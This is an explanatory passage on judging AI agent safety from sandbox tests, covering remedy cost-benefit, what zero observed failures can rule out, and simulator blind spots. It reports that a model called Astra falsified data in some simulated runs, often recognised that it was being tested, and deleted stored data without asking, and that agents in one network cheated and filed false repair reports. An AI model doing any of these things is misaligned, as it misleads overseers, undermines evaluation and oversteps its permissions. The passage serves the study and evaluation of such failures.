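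The decision does depend on the cause in one respect. Let q be the probability of a costly failure in the coming month, L the loss it would bring, b the share of the risk that a remedy removes, and C the remedy's monthly cost. The remedy is worth having if qbL is greater than C, or in other words if

q > C/(bL).

How much a remedy reduces risk can depend on what causes the failure. A remedy aimed at one mechanism removes no risk if a different mechanism is at work, but a remedy that blocks the harm by any route works whichever mechanism is responsible.

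The research team weighing imitation, a fault in the language model and a faulty tool as possible causes thought imitation 39% likely after reproducing the failure in its sandbox, but only 5% likely after reading the logs. Suppose that blocking messages would remove 90% of the risk if imitation is the cause and none otherwise, while checking every report against the actual state of the software would remove 80% whatever the cause. Suppose also that each remedy costs $10,000 a month and a failure costs $1 million.

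| Remedy | Share of risk removed | Worth having if the monthly probability of failure exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Block messages, judged before reading the logs | 35% | 2.9% |
| Block messages, judged after reading the logs | 4.5% | 22% |
| Check every report | 80% | 1.25% |
| Check every report with the faulty tool | 51% | 2.0% |

Blocking messages looked like a reasonable precaution before the team read the logs and a poor one afterwards, although the sandbox result had not changed. The case for checking reports was good both before and after. Checking would probably cost more than blocking messages, but given what the logs showed, it is better value as long as it costs less than about 18 times as much.

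The last row of the table shows that a remedy can seem to work whatever the cause and still fail for one of them. If the checker uses the same faulty tool to confirm that a repair succeeded, it will approve the false reports that the tool caused. The remedy then works only for the other two causes, which together are 64% likely. The team does not have to know which cause is right, but it should check whether the remedy would work for each cause it can think of.

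Researchers can demonstrate almost any number of possible failures, and no company can guard against them all, so showing that a failure is possible is usually not enough to justify a remedy. A single case in a sandbox shows only that q is above zero, while even the most effective remedy in the table is worthwhile only if q is above 1.25%. The company needs at least a rough idea of the rate, unless the loss would be enormous. If a failure would cost $1 billion instead of $1 million, checking reports would be worthwhile at a probability of about 1 in 80,000 a month. The precautionary argument is therefore strongest when the harm is severe and the remedy is cheap and broad. It gives little support to an expensive remedy that addresses only the mechanism a team simulated.

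### The system is safe because no failure appeared

A sandbox may show no failures because the failure is too rare to appear in the runs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) observes that people who deploy an agent naturally take a good benchmark score to mean that it is ready. A sandbox with no failures is even more tempting to read this way. If an agent fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops below 5% when p is greater than about 3/n, so n clean runs can rule out only failure rates above that.

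OpenAI also reports tests by Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained the harm that false data would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. By the formula, the true rate under that prompt could still be as high as 3/20,000, or 0.015%. At that rate, 10,000 agents that each filed ten reports a day would file 15 false reports daily.

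Even this limit assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the tasks in deployment. In Vaid's networks, cheating spread widely on one programming problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Someone who had tested only the second problem could have used the formula to conclude that fewer than 0.1% of agents in such networks cheat, even though results on one problem are very little evidence of how agents will behave on another.

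Williams and colleagues state in advance how rare a failure must be for their search to miss it. They assume that the search finds any new kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations, and they allow for up to ten new kinds. On those assumptions, finding nothing rules out a new kind that occurs more than about 2.9 times per 100,000 replies. A failure at that rate would appear 20 times on average and would have about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They add that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear among a million. The chance that it would is about 10%, so developers still need tests that deliberately provoke rare failures.

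Agents may also behave well because they recognise the test. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, given this level of awareness and the short time available for testing. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

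OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks by its staff is fairly good evidence that Astra misbehaves less than GPT-5.6 Sol on such tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, and 73 of Sol's. Astra's reasoning mentioned a test more often (9.6% of runs, against 2.8%), which could have made it look better. But when OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned one, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. The comparison could still be misleading if Astra often recognises a test without mentioning it. The simulation is much weaker evidence that Astra is safe, and OpenAI does not present it as a direct measure of safety outside the company.

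A sandbox can also pass an agent because its check can't detect the failure. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a smart-home simulator with real lights. In all 240 trials, the simulator reported that the light had done what the agent asked. A camera on the real light showed that in 42 of them it had not yet done so at the moment of the check, usually a fraction of a second after the command. A little later, the light was in the right state in all 240. The simulator therefore got the final state right but missed the delay, during which an agent might treat its task as finished. This delay hardly matters with a lamp, but it could with a heater that an agent treats as already off.

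A second simulator gave the same result as the first in every case that both could evaluate, so adding it would not have revealed the problem. The error rate from one home does not apply to other homes. At two other sites with different equipment, the final state and the state the software reported were correct in every trial, but the cameras there could not detect such brief failures.

Zhan and colleagues propose measuring how often a check that passes in simulation fails in deployment. They measured this on some of the equipment and used the results to predict which passes would fail on a set-up they had not yet measured. In all eleven later sessions, these predictions were better than ones that ignored what the check was meant to detect. A simple table of each device's past delays gave even better predictions in seven of the eight sessions with controlled lighting.

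The research team could use the same method to measure how well a pass in the sandbox predicts honest reporting in deployment. It could take 200 tasks that its agents reported honestly in the sandbox, find closely matching tasks in the company's records, and have someone check those repairs by hand. If 6 of the 200 deployed reports were false, then after a pass in the sandbox, the chance of a false report on a similar task in deployment would be about 3%.
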